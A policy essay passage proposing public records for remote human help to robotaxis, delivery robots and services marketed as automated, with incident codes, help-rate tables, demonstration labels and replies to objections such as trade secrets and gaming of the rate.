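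The images would have been of little use in Austin. There was no collision to trigger the recording, an agent's answer can come more than seven seconds before its consequences, and the car's cameras do not show what was on the agent's screen. UNECE's *ADS IWG*, a list of future work, includes remote assistance among the topics the first version of the rules did not address.

The UN regulation is not yet in force. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). It could enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation, so it would have to write similar requirements into its own law.

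A log is useful only if it still exists when someone asks for it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension 5-4-2026* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Its vehicles sent Ford performance data, but not data designed to reveal crashes. Consumer Reports proposes requiring companies that can monitor their vehicles to find and report those vehicles' crashes. This requirement would suit robotaxi companies particularly well, since their staff can look through the cars' cameras.

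Companies should keep the written log for years and the recordings of operators' screens for at least 90 days. After a collision, a traffic citation, or a complaint from the police or a school, they should extend that period until the investigation ends.

### Separate codes for watching, advising and driving

A public incident record needs to show what the remote operator was doing when the incident happened and what help the machine had received shortly before. Three codes would be enough to record this in most cases.

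- **Monitoring:** a person was watching this particular machine but sent it nothing.
- **Assistance:** a person had sent information, advice or an approval, and the machine was controlling its own movement.
- **Driving:** a person was directly controlling the machine's movement.

A record could carry more than one code, each with a start and end time. If nobody was connected, the company would enter "none", even if agents were on duty elsewhere. Separate codes would distinguish an operator driving the vehicle from an agent who did nothing, whereas NHTSA's single "Remote" value covers both.

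The categories already exist. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* separates monitoring, assistance and driving for Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes. IIHS has asked NHTSA to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. An April 2026 proposal to the UN group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would define types of remote support in the next version of the group's rules and includes definitions developed with a forthcoming international standard, ISO 26361.

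Remote assistance given after an incident should have its own code in the record. When the Waymo car hit the nine-year-old in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A reader who saw only "assistance" in the record might think the agent had advised the car before it hit her.

The codes should also apply to some events without a crash, including traffic violations and blocked ambulances. AAMVA's *Public Comments* (2026) argues that a pattern of minor failures can be an early sign of a wider defect, and criticises the current federal thresholds for leaving some of these failures out. AAMVA also wants the form to show whether the car was in conditions it was built for. The form already has a field for this, but a company may claim that its answer is confidential.

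In the United States, these codes would fit best in the permanent regulation NHTSA plans to write. According to UNECE's *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*, the agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on remote operations, and will take comments until July 31, 2027. Guidance could spread common definitions sooner, but companies could ignore it.

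### Help rates with a stated denominator

A help rate needs a definition of help, a denominator and a breakdown. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 miles in a quarter and its remote staff help 500 times. The company could report 50 instances of help per 1,000 miles, state what it counts as help, and break down the 500 instances.

| Kind of help | Software asked | Someone in or near the car asked | Operator stepped in unasked | Total per 1,000 miles |
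|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 290 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Approving or drawing a path | 140 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Remote driving | 30 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 460 | 25 | 15 | 50 |

Remote driving accounts for a tenth of the help in this table. If each takeover covers 50 metres, operators drive about 1.6 miles, or 0.016% of the distance. The company could quote the share of distance to suggest that people hardly matter, while a critic could use the share of help to suggest that they often drive. Publishing the counts, miles, hours and trips together would let readers calculate both shares.

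The column for unrequested help may matter most for safety. A request shows that the software detected a problem, but an operator who steps in unasked may have seen one that the software missed. The 15 cases in that column therefore deserve more attention than a similar number of routine requests.

The definition of help must include silent approval. Otherwise, a company could design its software to proceed after five seconds unless an agent objects, then report that most requests needed no answer. An agent who looked at the scene and let the car go still checked the decision. The company should also report how many hours its staff spent watching individual machines, because a fleet under constant observation might never send a request.

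The same method works for other robots with different denominators, such as deliveries and kilometres for a delivery robot, or tasks and working hours for a humanoid. Companies should count empty trips too. The public figures should be reported for each city every quarter, alongside collisions, traffic violations and stops of two minutes or more.

### Staff, location and qualifications

The public should know which countries the remote staff work in, what licences and training they need, and how many machines were in service for each person on duty. The ratio should cover both an average hour and the hour with the most machines per person, since an average alone would obscure an afternoon like that of the San Francisco power cut.

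Regulators need more detail, including how long requests waited in each hour and how the company would handle a sudden surge. They need it because, as DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) explains, if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, that intervention has to be part of the safety demonstration. A company that tells a regulator its agents answer within ten seconds should have to show how often they meet that time.

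Requirements could vary with the risk. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a driverless car needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than a car with a person behind the wheel. A pavement robot moving at walking pace might need even less strict safeguards than either, unless it also uses roads.

Only investigators should see records of an individual operator's training, shift and past errors. Publishing them after each incident would encourage people to blame the operator before anyone had examined the prompt or the camera view.

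### Labels for robot demonstrations

Robotics researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden person controls some or all of a robot while the participant thinks the robot is acting by itself. The method lets researchers study how people respond to abilities that the software does not have yet. Researchers need to tell readers of the published study about the hidden operator, even if the participant doesn't know.

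*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 such experiments from 2001 to 2011. In most of them, the human operator, or "wizard", handled speech. Many of the reports left out details a reader would need to judge the robot.

| What the study reported | Share of 54 studies |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the wizard could make the robot do | 90.7% |
| Limits on what the wizard could perceive or how they interpreted it | 11% |
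| Training the wizard before the experiment | 5.4% |
| Measuring the wizard's errors | 3.7% |

The gap between the top two rows matters for demonstrations because a wizard who can choose only from a fixed list of phrases may still hear the participant directly. The robot then speaks like a simple machine but appears to understand speech as well as a person does. Only two of the 54 studies reported measuring how often the wizard made mistakes, though others may have done so without reporting it.

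Riek responded with guidelines in the form of questions. They cover which parts of the robot were autonomous and which the wizard controlled, how many wizards there were, how much training they had, and how the researchers dealt with wizard error. They also cover whether the wizard knew the hypothesis and whether the participants found the simulation convincing.

Progress since then seems to have been slow. Spitale, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Checklist to systematically report user studies with robots*, offer another list, which includes the robot model, sample size and ethical approval. Their review, *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023), found that the wider field still lacked clear guidelines on making studies reproducible. This finding concerns much more than hidden operators, so it is only weak evidence that researchers ignored Riek's questions.

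A company's label could be much shorter than a research appendix. It should state which actions the software chose and which a person chose, whether the operator saw the scene directly or only through the robot's sensors, and how many attempts the company made. For Tesla's 2024 event in Burbank, a label based on the press reports might have read "Walking: onboard software. Many conversations and other interactions: remote operators." People could have read it in a few seconds, and the robots would still have received credit for their real achievement, walking through a crowd.

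The label has to be on the video itself, because people copy clips without their captions. At a live event, the presenter should say it aloud. The company should also keep the control log, so that a regulator investigating a misleading claim could check the label against it.

### A rule for services that claim automation

Software services need a different measure because they have no moving machine. A company that describes its service as automated should state the share of completed tasks in which any person did, approved or corrected part of the work before the customer received the result. The count must include contractors and suppliers' staff. The company should report work done afterwards, such as checking receipts once shoppers have left, as a separate figure.

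Under this rule, Presto could still have told restaurant owners how rarely their own employees stepped in, but it would also have had to state the share of orders its own human agents handled next to that figure. Amazon would have had to publish the share of visits that its staff reviewed, which might have settled the dispute over Just Walk Out. The rule would not cover labelling old recordings for training, although customers may want to know about it for privacy reasons.

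The company could estimate the share from a random sample instead of inspecting every order. If the true share were 70%, a sample of 1,000 orders would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of it. The statement should appear next to the claim of automation, in advertisements as well as investor documents.

### The school bus and the tree stump, coded again

The federal crash data has no entry for the Austin violation because it didn't involve a crash. It does have one for the Houston crash, which Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) reproduces. The coded fields list a verified ADS, a remote operator, a speed of 2 mph and a car "proceeding straight" within the conditions it was built for. The proposed record would separate the events much more clearly, and would also show what nobody has published.

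| Entry | Austin school bus | Houston tree stump |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Traffic violation without a collision | Collision with a fixed object |
| What moved the car at that moment | ADS | Apparently a remote operator |
| Help before the event | Assistance: answered a question | Assistance, driving or both |
| Who started the contact | Software | Not public |
| Prompt and reply | "is this a school bus with active signals?"; "No" | Not public |
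| Waiting time and network delay | Not public | Not public |
| Software's response to the help | Drove on after the reply | Not public |
| Operator's location | Novi, Michigan | Not public |

A reader of the public part of the Austin record would learn that the software was driving, that it asked a human agent for a fact, and that it moved after a wrong reply. This would distinguish the case from the violations Waymo traced to a prediction error. The reader would still not know why the agent answered "No", or whether the car would have moved anyway. Investigators could look for those answers in the screen recording and the software's plan.

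To keep readers from simply blaming the agent, the public record should also show how the software used the agent's answer, including whether the vehicle's sensors still detected the stop arms when it drove on.

For Houston, start and end times would resolve the ambiguity in Tesla's account. If the log showed assistance until the car was on the grass and remote driving after that, the software drove onto the slope following advice, and engineers should ask why it accepted the path. If an operator had been driving since the dead end, the camera view, the controls and the operator's training would deserve more attention. Darkness and rain are unlikely explanations, since the report gives the time as 14:26 and the weather as clear.

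The log should also show whether the car's automatic braking stayed active. The European Commission requires the braking to stay active when a person manually moves a fully automated vehicle at low speed, except after a failure. Even working sensors might have missed a hidden stump, but the log would show whether they had a chance to detect it.

### Objections to disclosure

**Trade secrets.** Detailed records reveal a company's weaknesses. In September 2025 a Tesla robotaxi turned into a car park entrance in Austin and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. In May 2026 another did almost the same thing in Dallas at 5 mph. Electrek noticed the similarity from the published descriptions. Competitors would like to know about a repeated failure, but so would safety researchers, and a bystander could have filmed either crash.

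The best reply to the concern that disclosure would help rivals is to divide the information by audience. Incident codes and quarterly totals give them little help in building a better car. Exact prompts, the software's plans and help rates for each type of situation could help them more, so only regulators and investigators should receive those. The concern justifies keeping those details from the public, but not hiding that a person was driving.

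In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 US adults, 89% said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. This is good evidence that people support reporting, but weaker evidence that they want the details published.

May Mobility told the senator that help rates mean little without a common standard. A standard would only partly solve this problem, because fleets drive in different places. Suppose two equally capable fleets each need help once every 10 miles in city centres and once every 100 miles on motorways. A fleet that drives 90% of its miles in city centres would need help about every 11 miles, while one that drives 90% of its miles on motorways would need it about every 53.

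Reporting a separate rate for each type of road would remove differences due to road type, but not those due to weather, traffic or caution. Crash rates have the same problem, and researchers still learn from them by comparing similar roads. Rankings of companies would remain unreliable, but a change in one company's rate on the same streets would be informative.

Regulators should keep hour-by-hour staffing figures confidential because an attacker might use them to time a flood of false requests to do the most harm. Quarterly averages and the country where staff work are much less useful to an attacker, so Nuro's general warning about security does not justify withholding them.

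Exact times and places could also reveal a passenger's movements. When someone extracts the ADS entries together with a vehicle's crash-recorder data, the EU rule replaces dates and times with the interval before the crash. A public record could do the same, using entries such as "Operator took control 12 seconds before impact" to give the relevant timing without identifying the trip.

The EU regulation recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates with six months of use, or about 14 a day. A busy robotaxi could fill that storage much sooner. Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles a day in early 2026. At Cruise's old rate of one remote session every five miles, a car driven that far would have 38 sessions a day. With at least two timestamps per session, it would fill the storage within about 33 days.

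More storage would be cheap, however. If every session lasted 20 seconds and its screen recording took up five megabytes, a fleet of 3,000 such cars would produce about 570 gigabytes a day. Keeping 90 days of recordings would cost roughly $1,000 a month, assuming two cents per gigabyte per month. Expert review would cost more. Examining 1,000 requests at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, which is trivial for Waymo but a burden for a small delivery company. Small fleets could review fewer cases and accept a less precise estimate.

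Once a help rate is public, a company can improve it by making its software request help less often. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting no target for the rate and by publishing failures beside it. They should also ask companies for the rules that trigger a request and for notice of any change to them. Manufacturers already have to describe these rules when they apply for EU approval.

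These measures do not fully answer the objection, because the worst cases may not appear in the company's log. If a car misses something important once every 10,000 miles without asking for help, reviewers would need to examine about 30,000 miles of driving to have a 95% chance of finding one case. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about an hour and a quarter, so software could search the recordings for likely failures, but the software might miss the same things the car does. Records from outside the company would be a better check. Austin's school buses, for example, carry cameras that record passing cars whether or not those cars asked for help.
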